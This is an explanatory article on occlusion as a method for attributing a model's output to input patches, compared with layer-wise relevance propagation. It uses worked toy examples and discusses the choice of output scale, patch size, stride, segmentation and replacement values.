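# Explaining a Model's Output by Hiding Patches of Its Input: Method, Cost and Comparison with Relevance Propagation

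## What occlusion and relevance propagation each compute

Occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) both produce an attribution, which is a score for each part of an input that measures how much that part contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. In occlusion, the user hides one part of the input, such as a region of a photograph, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. If covering a dog's face sharply lowers the score for "dog" and covering the grass behind it changes nothing, then that output depended on the face and not the grass. LRP passes the output score backward through the network, layer by layer, until each part of the input has a share of it. People usually display the scores for an image as a heatmap.

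In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) consider a network that takes an input with N features and produces C outputs, one per class if it is a classifier. The user picks one output to explain, usually the one for the correct class, and the attribution method returns N numbers, one per feature. A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output. In a classifier, it produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a last step turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Here f(x) is the logit of the chosen class on input x, following Sarpong and Commey's (2026) survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

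An attribution covers one input and one output. The course notes *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) list this as a drawback of occlusion, since a heatmap for one photograph does not by itself support any general conclusion about the model.

### Hiding a patch

A single pixel carries little information that its neighbours do not also carry, so hiding pixels one by one is rarely useful. Occlusion normally works on patches. A patch is a group of neighbouring input elements that the user hides together: a square of pixels, an irregular segment that follows the outline of an object or, in text, a token (a word or piece of a word). The occlusion score of a patch p is

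f(x) − f(x with patch p replaced)

A positive score means that the output fell when the patch was hidden, so the patch had been supporting it. A negative score means that the patch had been holding the output down. The patch has to be replaced with something, perhaps flat grey or a blur, because most image networks accept only complete images. For text, *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) describes two versions. The user either sets the word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model) to zero and leaves the other words alone, or drops the word from the sentence.

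Anyone who can submit inputs to the model and read its outputs can compute this formula without access to the model's internals. The computation takes one forward pass for the original input and one more for each patch.

Occlusion goes back to Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They had trained an eight-layer image classifier on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, and they wanted to know whether it located the object in a picture or relied on the surroundings. They slid a grey square across a photograph and, at each position, recorded the probability of the correct class and the most probable label. In a photograph of a pomeranian and a ball, the top label stayed "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but it became "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face and left the ball in view.

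Zeiler and Fergus also tracked the most active group of detectors in the network's top convolutional layer. In a second photograph, of a car, these detectors responded most strongly to lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. In a third, which contained several objects, the detectors responded most strongly to faces, but the output depended on the dog. Strong activity inside a network is therefore a poor guide to which parts of an image the output depends on, which is a good reason to measure the output directly. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the model locates objects, but they published maps for only three photographs. That is enough to show that the method gives readable results, but it is weak evidence for a claim about the classifier as a whole.

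### Why this is not a gradient

Many attribution methods start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when an input changes by an infinitely small amount. Occlusion instead makes a large change by removing a whole patch. This difference changes the attributions even in very simple models.

Ancona and colleagues give an example with two investments. A linear model predicts the capital after ten years as 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums invested. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, whatever the sums, so an investor with a spare dollar should put it in the second. If the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the predicted capital is 115,000. Setting the first investment to zero lowers the prediction by 105,000, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 10,000. The first investment therefore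 has a much larger occlusion score, even though its gradient is smaller. The gradient is the right quantity for deciding what to change, and the occlusion score is the right one for accounting for the capital already predicted.

*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) draws the same distinction for images. Partial derivatives show which changes to a picture would raise or lower the classifier's score for "car", not which parts of the picture are evidence for a car.

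The gap widens when a model's response levels off. Suppose the output is 6·min(1, x), where min takes the smaller number, and x is 3. Small changes to x leave the output at 6, so the gradient is zero, but setting x to zero lowers the output by 6. Ancona and colleagues show that when the replacement value is zero, the occlusion score equals the input's value times the average gradient between zero and that value. Here the gradient is 6 as x goes from 0 to 1 and zero from 1 to 3, so it averages 2, and the occlusion score is 3 times 2, or 6.

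### An example with three patches

A model small enough to write out in full makes the methods easier to compare. Let an image have three patches, a, b and c, each either visible (1) or hidden (0), and let the output be

f = 6·min(1, a + b) + 2c

In a hypothetical photograph, patches a and b each show a pomeranian and patch c shows a dog lead. The output f is the logit for "pomeranian". One visible dog adds 6 to f, and a second adds nothing more. The lead adds 2 whether or not a dog is visible. A mask lists which patches are visible in one forward pass, so three patches give eight possible masks.

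| Mask (a, b, c) | Visible patches | Output f |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | none | 0 |
| 100 | a | 6 |
| 010 | b | 6 |
| 110 | a and b | 6 |
| 001 | c | 2 |
| 101 | a and c | 8 |
| 011 | b and c | 8 |
| 111 | all | 8 |

The full image gives 8. Hiding a leaves mask 011, which also gives 8, so the occlusion score of a is 0. The score of b is 0 for the same reason. Hiding c leaves 110, which gives 6, so c scores 2. The lead is therefore the only part of the photograph with a nonzero score, although three quarters of the output depends on the presence of a dog.

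Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a network of the same shape to criticise occlusion. Two inputs both equal 1, and either alone brings the output to its maximum, so setting one of them to zero changes nothing. The gradient is also zero there. They conclude that methods of this kind can underestimate inputs whose contribution has saturated, so that increasing it has no further effect. This criticism is fair if the scores are supposed to divide up the output of 8, because 0, 0 and 2 do not add up to 8. But each score is exactly the change in output when its patch is hidden and the other two stay.

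### Sharing the output backward

LRP, unlike occlusion, is designed to divide up the output. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method, which begins with an ordinary forward pass. Neuron i, with activation aᵢ, sends the amount aᵢwᵢₖ to neuron k in the layer above, where wᵢₖ is the weight of the connection, and neuron k receives the sum of these amounts. LRP keeps the individual amounts and uses them when it works back through the network.

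The output neuron starts with a relevance equal to f(x). It then hands this relevance down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them sent. In general, if neuron k holds relevance Rₖ, the share that goes to neuron i is

Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / (sum of the amounts that all neurons sent to k)

If neuron k has a relevance of 8 and received 3 from one neuron and 1 from another, those two neurons get relevances of 6 and 2. The relevance of a neuron that feeds several neurons in the layer above is the sum of its shares from each. This step repeats layer by layer down to the pixels, and a patch's score is the sum of its pixels' scores.

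Each neuron redistributes all the relevance it receives, so the total relevance is the same in every layer and the input scores add up to f(x). Bach and colleagues call this conservation. In the example with three patches, a method that conserves the total must distribute all 8 points among a, b and c, whereas the occlusion scores add up to only 2.

LRP scores every input in one backward pass, however many there are, but it requires access to the network's weights and activations. Bastings and Filippova point out that it also requires a custom backward pass, with separate rules for each kind of layer. Even for ordinary layers, the formula above has to be modified because positive and negative amounts can cancel, leaving a divisor close to zero. Several modifications are in use, and they do not all give the same heatmap.

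Conservation guarantees very little on its own, because how informative an LRP score is depends on the rule for sharing the output among the inputs. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many procedures can satisfy, and they give an example of a bad one, which shares the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. If f = 3x₁ − x₂ and both inputs equal 1, then f is 2, and this rule gives the first input 1.5 and the second 0.5. The total is right, but the second input appears to support an output that it lowers. Sharing in proportion to the signed contributions gives 3 and −1, which also add up to 2 and have the correct signs.

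### Where the two methods agree

Occlusion also gives the scores 3 and −1. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output from 2 to −1, so x₁ scores 3. Setting x₂ to zero raises the output from 2 to 3, so x₂ scores −1.

The investment model behaves the same way. LRP starts with 115,000 and shares it in proportion to contributions of 105,000 and 10,000, so each investment's score equals its contribution, which is also its occlusion score. In a linear model, each input adds its weight times its value to the output, independently of the other inputs. Removing an input subtracts that product from the output, so occlusion and LRP both assign the product as the input's score. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, a study that applies LRP to recordings of people walking, presents the method as extending this reading of linear models to deep networks.

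The two methods agree under two conditions. First, the replacement must be zero. If the user replaces the first investment with 20,000 dollars, its occlusion score drops to 1.05 × 80,000, or 84,000, while LRP, which replaces nothing, still gives 105,000. Second, the model must have no constant term, or the user must leave that term out when dividing the output among the inputs. If a fixed gift of 5,000 dollars is added to the predicted capital, the occlusion scores don't change, because removing either investment leaves the gift in place, and they now fall 5,000 short of the total. One option that Bach and colleagues give for conserving the total in linear models is to divide the constant equally among the inputs, which would make the scores 107,500 and 12,500.

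Ancona and colleagues prove a more general result about five methods, including occlusion of one feature at a time with a zero replacement and a common variant of LRP. For all five, the scores of any group of features, whatever its size, add up to the change in output from removing the whole group if and only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. In that case, all five methods give identical scores. Ancona and colleagues reason that one number per feature cannot represent how features interact.

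This occasionally happens with a real network. Ancona and colleagues trained a very shallow network to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, and found the five methods equivalent on it, apparently because each word's contribution depended little on its context. On Inception V3, a much deeper image classifier, the methods gave different results. In the example with three patches, the only nonlinear term is min(1, a + b). Patch c is added separately, so its occlusion score of 2 is the amount it adds whichever other patches are hidden.

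### Testing a ranking by deletion

When two methods disagree about the same output, people cannot tell which is better just by looking at the heatmaps. Samek and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 3. A heatmap can look sensible because it highlights the whole digit, yet not mark the parts that distinguish a 3 from an 8. A useful heatmap would also mark the empty space on the left, where an 8 has strokes. Ancona and colleagues add that people tend to favour heatmaps that match their expectations, which may differ from what the network does.

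The deletion test measures the quality of an explanation instead of relying on a viewer's judgement. It ranks patches by their importance according to the explanation, hides them cumulatively from most to least important, and records the model's output after each step. Samek and colleagues developed an early version for colour images, called region perturbation. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) uses the more common name, pixel flipping, and summarises the result as the area under the curve of outputs. A smaller area is better because hiding the most important patches first should lower the output early.

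Suppose an explanation of the three-patch image ranks a first, then b, then c. The output is 8 for the full image, stays at 8 when a is hidden, falls to 2 when b is hidden as well, and reaches 0 when all three are hidden. The mean of these four outputs is 4.5. Hiding c first, then b, then a gives 8, 6, 6 and 0, with a mean of 5.0. For this reverse order, a higher mean is better, because hiding the least important patches first should keep the output high for as long as possible.

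Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, combine the two runs into one number, the symmetric relevance gain (SRG). It is the average output when the least important patches go first, minus the average when the most important go first. For the order a, b, c that is 5.0 − 4.5, or +0.5. A random ranking scores zero on average, and no ranking of these three patches does better than +0.5. (Blücher and colleagues divide the summed outputs by the number of patches instead of the number of outputs, which stretches the scale and leaves the order of methods unchanged.)

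The deletion test hides patches as occlusion does, so its results also depend on the choice of replacement. SRG was an attempt to reduce that dependence. Blücher and colleagues (2024) ranked several explanation methods under 40 set-ups that differed in the replacement, the number of patches and the model. Hiding the most important patches first produced 17 different rankings of the methods, hiding the least important first produced 23, and SRG produced 7. However, *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tested 12 attribution methods with ten replacements on another image classifier and found that the SRG ranking changed with the replacement about as much as the rankings from either order alone. The paper attributes the difference to the 2024 experiments having left out the replacements that remove the most information from the image. SRG values are therefore comparable only when they come from the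 same replacement.

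## Choosing the output to measure and the patches to hide

Before running occlusion, a user has to choose which output to use as f and how to divide the input into patches. The formula doesn't specify either, and both choices affect the heatmap.

### Probability, logit or difference of logits

The last step of a classifier, the softmax, raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. With two classes, the probability of one class depends only on the margin m, which is its logit minus the other logit:

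p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

This curve is almost flat when the margin is large. If hiding a patch cuts the margin from 10 to 5, the probability falls only from 0.99995 to 0.9933. The patch accounted for half of the margin, but its score on the probability scale is only 0.007.

The example with three patches shows a further problem. Suppose the only other class always has a logit of 0, so the margin equals f. Hiding the lead in the full photograph lowers f from 8 to 6 and the probability by 0.002. Hiding the lead when both dogs are already hidden lowers f from 2 to 0 and the probability by 0.38. The lead adds 2 to the logit in both cases, but its effect on the probability is almost 180 times larger when the dogs are hidden.

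Gradients have the same problem. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) shows that including the softmax multiplies the gradient of the target logit by p(1 − p), which approaches zero as p approaches 1. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which traces a language model's output back to its internal components, starts from the logit partly for this reason. LRP as described above also starts from the logit, so for a fair comparison occlusion should measure the logit too.

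A single logit can change even when the classification doesn't. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out, and that amount can vary with the input. If hiding a patch of sky lowers every logit by 3, the sky gets a logit score of 3 even though no probability changes. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem by altering an image classifier so that activity in one corner of a late layer shifts all the logits together. Heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, then highlight the upper left corner of the image when they explain the logit, but are the same as before the alteration when they explain the probability. Because the fault was planted, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training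 produces such shifts, but they can also distort occlusion scores based on a single logit.

The difference between two logits avoids both problems, because a shift common to all classes cancels and the scale never flattens. However, the scores depend on the choice of rival class. If the lead also adds 2 to the logit for "greyhound", its score for "pomeranian" is still 2, but its score for "pomeranian" minus "greyhound" is 0, because a lead is evidence of a dog but not of either breed.

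People who can see only probabilities can still use this scale. The logarithm of the ratio between two classes' probabilities equals the difference between their logits. The log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), compares one class with all the others together. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) uses log-odds to explain models whose top probability often exceeds 0.95. In its illustration, two cues support the same prediction, and removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The conversion needs no extra forward passes, but a probability rounded to exactly 1 has infinite log-odds.

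The difference of logits suits the question of why the model chose one class over another, while the plain logit suits a comparison with LRP. Probability is the right output when someone acts on the probability itself. If a clinic recalls every patient whose scan scores above 0.9, it may want to know which regions could bring a scan below that line. A patch is unimportant for that purpose if hiding it lowers the probability from 0.99995 to 0.9933. For regression models, which predict a number such as a person's age, *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) describes occlusion as measuring the change in the prediction's residual.

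Papers differ on whether to measure the logit or the probability. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, define occlusion using the logit, while Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, define it as a drop in probability. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) criticizes attribution methods for often leaving the choice unclear. It found that the choice mattered less as the number of classes grew, but it compared gradient-based methods and relatives of Grad-CAM, not occlusion.

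### What a negative score means

A patch with a negative score lowers the output, and is often evidence for another class. MathWorks' *Understand Network Predictions Using Occlusion* gives the example of Laika, a cross between a poodle and a cocker spaniel. The classifier has no class for this mix, and labels her "miniature poodle" with a probability of only 23%. Her head, back and ears have positive scores for that class, and her mouth and legs have negative ones. In a separate map for "Tibetan terrier", her mouth and ears have positive scores. MathWorks inferred that the classifier would tend to label photographs centred on her face "Tibetan terrier", and it did so for the one photograph MathWorks tried.

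The meaning of a score's sign also depends on which output is measured. A negative score on a logit means that hiding the patch raised the class's own logit. A probability or a difference of logits can also rise because a competing class's logit fell, so a negative score on either may occur even when the class's own logit hasn't changed.

Some analyses discard the sign of the scores. Nishankar and colleagues take the absolute value of every map before evaluating it, and *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) averages absolute changes to rank the channels of brain recordings. In the earlier model f = 3x₁ − x₂, this would change the second input's score from −1 to 1. Absolute values are adequate for finding where a model is sensitive, but they don't show which inputs support its answer.

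### Patch size

In the three-patch example, a and b each score 0 when hidden alone. Hidden together as one patch, they score 6, because the output falls from 8 to 2. Expanding the formula shows why. For patches that are either visible or hidden, min(1, a + b) equals a + b − ab, so

f = 6a + 6b − 6ab + 2c

Hiding a removes 6a, which lowers the output by 6, and −6ab, which raises it by 6, so the output doesn't change. Hiding both dogs removes all three terms, and the output falls by 6. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves more generally that, when hidden features are replaced with zero, a patch's occlusion score is the sum of its features' separate effects and of all the interactions that involve them. Enlarging a patch therefore changes which interactions count toward its score, and the new score need not equal the sum of the scores of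 the smaller patches within it.

The merged patch finds the dogs, but it can't show how the model uses them. Four different models would give it the same score:

| Contribution of the dogs | Hide a | Hide b | Hide both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6a (only a counts) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3a + 3b (each adds half) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 6ab (both are needed) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6·min(1, a + b) (either is enough) | 0 | 0 | 6 |

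Hiding small patches distinguishes these models, but in the last one it doesn't detect the dogs at all. The patch therefore has to match the size of the evidence, which the user doesn't know in advance.

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, show both kinds of mismatch with a tennis ball on a black background. The image is 224 pixels wide, the ball is 19 or 84 pixels wide, and the hiding square is 5, 17, 29, 41 or 53 pixels wide. For the large ball, the three smallest squares give blank heatmaps because enough of the ball stays visible. For the small ball, the highlighted region grows with the square until it is much larger than the ball. The blank heatmaps may be partly due to measuring probability as the output, since the classifier was already 99.8% confident.

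Maps of photographs also depend on the patch size. Ancona and colleagues explain one photograph using grey squares of several sizes, and the map focuses on the main subject only with the bigger squares, which they attribute to the network's nonlinearity. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) varies the patch size for a photograph of an elephant and notes that the resulting maps are not just averages of one another. With single-pixel patches, the signs became hard to interpret. Bansal and colleagues repeated their test on 1,735 ImageNet photographs and found that changing the size of the square altered the maps more than changing the settings of two other attribution methods did.

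Published recommendations for patch size differ. *Grad-CAM* (2016) tried six mask sizes from 10 to 90 pixels and preferred 35, while *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* preferred 10. A 35-pixel square covers about twelve times the area of a 10-pixel one, yet both papers justify their choice as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. This justification concerns how the heatmap looks and gives no reason to think either size matches the evidence these classifiers use.

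A better starting point is the size of the feature the user suspects the model relies on, such as a lesion, a wheel or a caption. If the user doesn't suspect a particular feature, the trade-offs between smaller and larger patches can guide the choice. Smaller patches show finer detail but give noisier maps, according to MathWorks. Larger patches need fewer forward passes, but *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (2025), which explains fault detection in machines, found that they made it harder to separate the contributions of different signal components.

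### Stride and overlap

The stride is the distance the window moves between positions. If it equals the window's width, the patches tile the image without overlapping. With a 16-pixel window and a stride of 8, neighbouring windows overlap by half, so a pixel away from the border falls inside four windows. The usual way to turn the window scores into a pixel map is to give each pixel the average score of the windows that contain it. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) does this with a window of 5 × 5 pixels and a stride of 1, so most pixels get the average of 25 scores.

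Averaging the scores of overlapping windows makes a map smoother but also blurs it. For example, a 5-pixel window might slide with a stride of 1 along a row in which only one pixel affects the output. Each window that covers that pixel scores 1, and every other window scores 0. The decisive pixel averages 1, and the averages on either side fall to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and then 0. The peak is in the right place, but nine pixels have nonzero scores instead of one.

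A patch's averaged score also depends on which patches are next to it. Suppose the three patches are in a row, with the dogs in a and b and the lead in c, and a sliding window covers two patches at a time. Hiding a and b scores 6, and hiding b and c scores 2. Patch a is only in the first window and gets 6, b is in both and gets the average, 4, and c gets 2. The model treats a and b identically, but b scores lower because it shares a window with the lead. If the lead is between the two dogs instead, no window hides both dogs, and all three patches get 2, even though the model and the contents of the photograph are the same.

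Too little overlap creates a different problem by leaving grid patterns in the map. The medical imaging library MONAI used to overlap its windows by 25%. *Update default overlap value in occlusion_sensitivity to 0.6* (kavin2003, 2025), a change the project accepted in May 2025, reported that this produced patterns severe enough to make most maps unusable. The evidence was a handful of images compared by eye. The contributor chose 60% as a compromise between appearance and computation, but thought 99% would be closer to the original method.

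Software defaults differ enough that two people who run "occlusion" on the same image may be using quite different procedures. The table below covers Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch; MONAI, as described in *Visualizations*; MATLAB, as described in MathWorks' *occlusionSensitivity*; and Xplique, as described in *Occlusion sensitivity*. Sizes are in pixels.

| Library | Default patch width | Default stride | Output measured |
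|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | None (the user must choose) | 1 | Whatever the supplied function returns |
| MONAI | 16 | About 6 (60% overlap) | Probability |
| MATLAB (MathWorks) | 20% of the input, or 45 on a 224-pixel image | 10% of the input, or 22 | Probability, for classifiers |
| Xplique | 3 | 3 | Whatever the model returns; the documentation defines the method on logits |

Default patch sizes range from 3 to 45 pixels. Judging by the tennis-ball experiment, a 3-pixel patch could easily give a blank map for a large object. Xplique's own example uses 10-pixel patches with a stride of 2.

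Three smaller details can also mislead. MONAI's map shows the probability that remains when a region is hidden, so low values mark the important regions, unlike in an occlusion score. Captum may cut off the last window at the edge of an image, which hides less of the input, so scores at the border are not strictly comparable with the rest. MATLAB can enlarge a coarse map to the size of the photograph by smooth interpolation, but this adds no measurements.

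### Squares, tokens and segments

The simplest way to divide an image is into a grid of squares, which requires no assumptions about the content. But the borders fall in arbitrary places, so they may cut a face in half or put part of a dog in the same square as part of a fence.

A vision transformer provides a natural grid for the patches because it divides the image into non-overlapping squares. It turns each square into a token, a list of numbers that the later layers process. The common model ViT-B/16 uses squares of 16 × 16 pixels, so a 224 × 224 pixel image gives 14 × 14 = 196 image tokens (*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, 2025). If the patches coincide with these squares, hiding one patch replaces the content of exactly one token at the network's input and leaves the other 195 unchanged there.

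If a 16-pixel window aligned with a token moves 8 pixels right and 8 down, it straddles four tokens and covers a quarter of each. It still hides 256 pixels, but no token disappears. Suppose the model can recognise a dog's eye from a token as long as half of the token is visible. The aligned window hides the eye and gets a high score, while the straddling window leaves three quarters of that token visible and scores zero. The straddling window can also score too high. It turns each of the four tokens into a mixture of photograph and grey that probably never appeared in training, and the output may fall for that reason alone. We can't tell these two effects apart from the score. With a 16-pixel window and a stride of 1, only about one position in 220 lines up with the tokens.

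Segments follow the content of the image instead. SLIC, a widely used algorithm, groups nearby pixels of similar colour into segments called superpixels. These avoid what Bansal and colleagues call the "square artifact", the block-shaped region that a sliding square leaves on a heatmap. But superpixels don't always match objects. A brown dog with a white chest may be split into two segments, and a brown dog on a brown sofa may end up in the same segment as the sofa. The user also has to choose the number of segments, which can strongly affect the explanation.

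Segment Anything, a model that Meta released in 2023, outlines whole objects and their parts, so its segments are easier to name in a report. "Hiding the wheel lowered the score by 4" is easier to understand than the same statement about a square at row 9, column 5. But the model's evidence may not be divided into the objects that people recognise. In the three-patch example, a perfect object segmenter would give each dog its own segment, and both segments would score 0. A cruder colour-based method might merge two pomeranians that sit side by side into one segment, which would score 6.

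Irregular segments have two further drawbacks. They differ in area, so a large background segment may score higher than a small one only because hiding it removes more of the picture. A segment that follows an object's outline exactly can also reveal the object, since a grey shape with a dog's ears and tail still looks somewhat like a dog. A square patch hides the outline along with the object, but it also hides some of the background.

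### Checking a map with a shifted grid and with other sizes

Two checks that take little compute show how much of a map comes from the choice of patches. Both keep the model, the output and the replacement fixed.

In the shift check, the user moves the grid half a patch to the right and half a patch down (16 pixels in each direction for 32-pixel patches), runs occlusion again and compares the two maps, leaving out the strips at the edge where the patches are incomplete. Half a patch is the largest useful shift, because shifting by a full patch puts the borders back where they started. A rank correlation roughly measures how well the maps agree, but it is more informative to check whether the conclusion still holds, for example that the dog matters more than the lead.

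A map that changes when the grid shifts indicates that the patch borders are cutting through the evidence. In the earlier row of three patches, a grid that hides a and b together and c alone gives scores of 6 and 2. Moving the grid by half its width hides a alone and then b and c together, and the scores become 0 and 2. The dogs seem decisive on the first grid and irrelevant on the second. Neither map should then be trusted on its own, and the remedy is a larger patch or overlapping windows. Much smaller changes can matter too. When Bansal and colleagues changed the width of a 53-pixel square by one pixel, the maps hardly changed, but on two ordinary classifiers their accuracy at locating the object varied by about 10% of its average.

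On a vision transformer, the shifted grid should stay aligned with the tokens. It does if each patch covers 2 × 2 tokens, because half a patch is then one token wide. If each patch is a single token, shifting by half a patch makes patches straddle tokens, and the map could change because of that rather than because the borders were badly placed.

In the size check, the user repeats the map at two or three patch sizes, such as 16, 32 and 64 pixels, with the small patches fitting exactly inside the large ones. The user then compares each large patch's score with the sum of the scores of the small patches inside it. If the two match, the parts seem to contribute independently. If the large patch scores much more than the sum, this suggests that the parts can substitute for each other, as with the two dogs, where the large patch scores 6 and the small ones score 0 each. If it scores much less,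 this suggests that the output depends on the parts being present together, as in the 6ab row of the earlier table, where the merged patch scores 6 and its parts add up to 12. If a highlighted region grows with the patch size, like the one around the small tennis ball, the evidence is smaller than the patch, and the region's width on the map is not the evidence's real extent.

This comparison works only on logits or differences of logits. Suppose two patches independently add 5 each to a margin of 10. Hiding either one lowers the margin by 5, and hiding both lowers it by 10, as expected for independent patches. On the probability scale, hiding either one lowers the output by only 0.007, but hiding both lowers it by 0.5, so the patches look like substitutes.

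A large patch may also score higher than its parts because a big grey square makes the photograph unlike the training images. Repeating the size check with a different replacement for the hidden pixels helps distinguish this effect from a real interaction between the parts.

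## Choosing what replaces a hidden patch

The first layer of a convolutional network slides small filters across the image and multiplies the pixel values under each filter by a set of weights. Every pixel therefore needs a value, so we cannot simply remove a patch, as Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*.

An occlusion score compares the hidden patch with whatever replaces it. In the three-patch photograph, the lead could be replaced with grey, with grass, or with a cat's tail, which is evidence for another class. The occlusion formula is the same for all three, but the scores could differ. None of them is the "true" score, so the user has to decide which comparison is worth making.

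### Flat colours and blur

Filling the patch with a flat colour takes the least computation. People often call this colour "zero", but most image software subtracts the average colour of the training set before the picture enters the network. Zero is black before that step and the average colour after it, which for ImageNet is a mid-grey. Black is popular because people assume that values near zero are neutral. Jain and colleagues argue that the choice is still arbitrary if only part of the image is black, or if the network adds constants inside its layers. Black can also give badly misleading results. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) reports that a black patch over farmland raised the probability of "agricultural land" from 0.90 to 0.99.

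A flat colour also fails when it resembles the thing it covers. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) used a photograph of a sticking plaster to test eight ways of choosing the colour, including black, the average of the hidden segment and the average of its neighbours. They used LIME, which hides random sets of segments and fits a linear model to the outputs. LIME did not rank the plaster first with any of the eight colours. They picked this photograph because the default colour failed on it, so the test shows that the failure can persist across all eight choices, but not how often it happens.

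Blur keeps the coarse colours and removes the fine detail, so blurring a patch tests whether the model needs that detail. It often hides too little. Jain and colleagues blurred whole ImageNet photographs and could still roughly identify the labels by eye. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, blurred the whole of each of 2,000 photographs, and a classifier still gave the target class an average probability of 0.32, compared with 0.001 for a random guess.

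Agarwal and Nguyen also compared how well different replacements remove an object. They replaced the bird in 1,000 photographs in four ways and measured how accurately a classifier identified the species. Its accuracy was 92.3% on the original photographs, 26.4% with the bird blurred, 13.3% with it greyed out, 8.9% when a generative model filled in background, and 4.4% with random noise. The bird's outline survives blurring and greying, which probably explains part of the difference. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from the scenery, since a beach already narrows down the species. Noise removed the most information although it looks the least natural, so a replacement can hide an object well without looking realistic.

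### Averaging over many replacements

A single colour ties the score to one arbitrary choice. Another option is to draw K replacements r₁, …, r_K from some distribution and average the outputs:

score of p = f(x) − (1/K) · Σₖ f(x with p replaced by rₖ)

Drawing K replacements from a distribution takes K forward passes per patch instead of one. The result depends on the distribution, and the two main kinds are marginal and conditional. Marginal replacement ignores the rest of the image, for example by copying the same region from random training photographs. Conditional replacement draws only content that fits the pixels still visible. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent, which parts of a photograph rarely are.

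Marginal and conditional replacement can give very different scores, as the lead in the three-patch example shows. Suppose that 1% of training photographs have a lead in that position, but 80% of those with two pomeranians do. Under marginal replacement the average output is 0.01 × 8 + 0.99 × 6, or 6.02, and the lead scores 1.98. Under conditional replacement the average is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6, or 7.6, and the lead scores only 0.4. The marginal score is close to what the lead adds to the logit, while the conditional score counts only what it adds beyond what the dogs already imply about it. Someone auditing the classifier for reliance on leads needs the marginal score, because the model uses the lead whether or not the dogs make it predictable.

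Conditional replacement can also make a regularity in the photographs look like a property of the model. The model 6ab from the earlier table needs both dogs, so with a zero replacement, a and b each score 6. If pomeranians always came in pairs, a perfect conditional generator would restore the missing dog, and each would score 0. Hiding both at once and filling the space with grass would still score 6. These are the same scores as for 6·min(1, a + b), the model for which either dog is enough.

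### Prediction difference analysis

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, turned this kind of averaging into a full occlusion method called prediction difference analysis. They built on a 2008 method by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko that removes one feature at a time. The goal is the probability the classifier would give to class c if the content of the patch were unknown:

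p(c | x without the patch) = Σᵣ p(r | rest of the image) · p(c | image with r in the patch)

The sum runs over everything the patch could contain. The 2008 method simplified the sum by drawing r from the feature's overall distribution, which is marginal replacement. Zintgraf and colleagues wanted the conditional version but could not model a patch's contents given the whole rest of the photograph, so they assumed that a patch depends mostly on the pixels right next to it.

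The procedure places a 10 × 10 window on the image and a 14 × 14 square around it, which leaves a border two pixels wide. A multivariate normal distribution, fitted to squares of this size, supplies ten fillings for the window that match the border. The classifier runs on each of the ten images, and the method averages the ten probabilities. The score of the window is the weight of evidence,

log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x without the patch), where odds = p/(1 − p)

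This is the previous section's log-odds scale in base 2, so a score of 1 means hiding the patch halves the odds. The window then moves on, and the method averages the scores from overlapping windows as usual.

Because the method averages probabilities before taking the logarithm, one filling that sharply lowers the probability can dominate the score. Suppose the original probability is 0.999, nine fillings leave it unchanged and the tenth drops it to 0.001. The averaged probability is about 0.90, which gives a weight of evidence of 6.8. Averaging the ten log-odds instead would give 2.0. Users who compare scores from different implementations should check whether each one averages before or after taking the logarithm.

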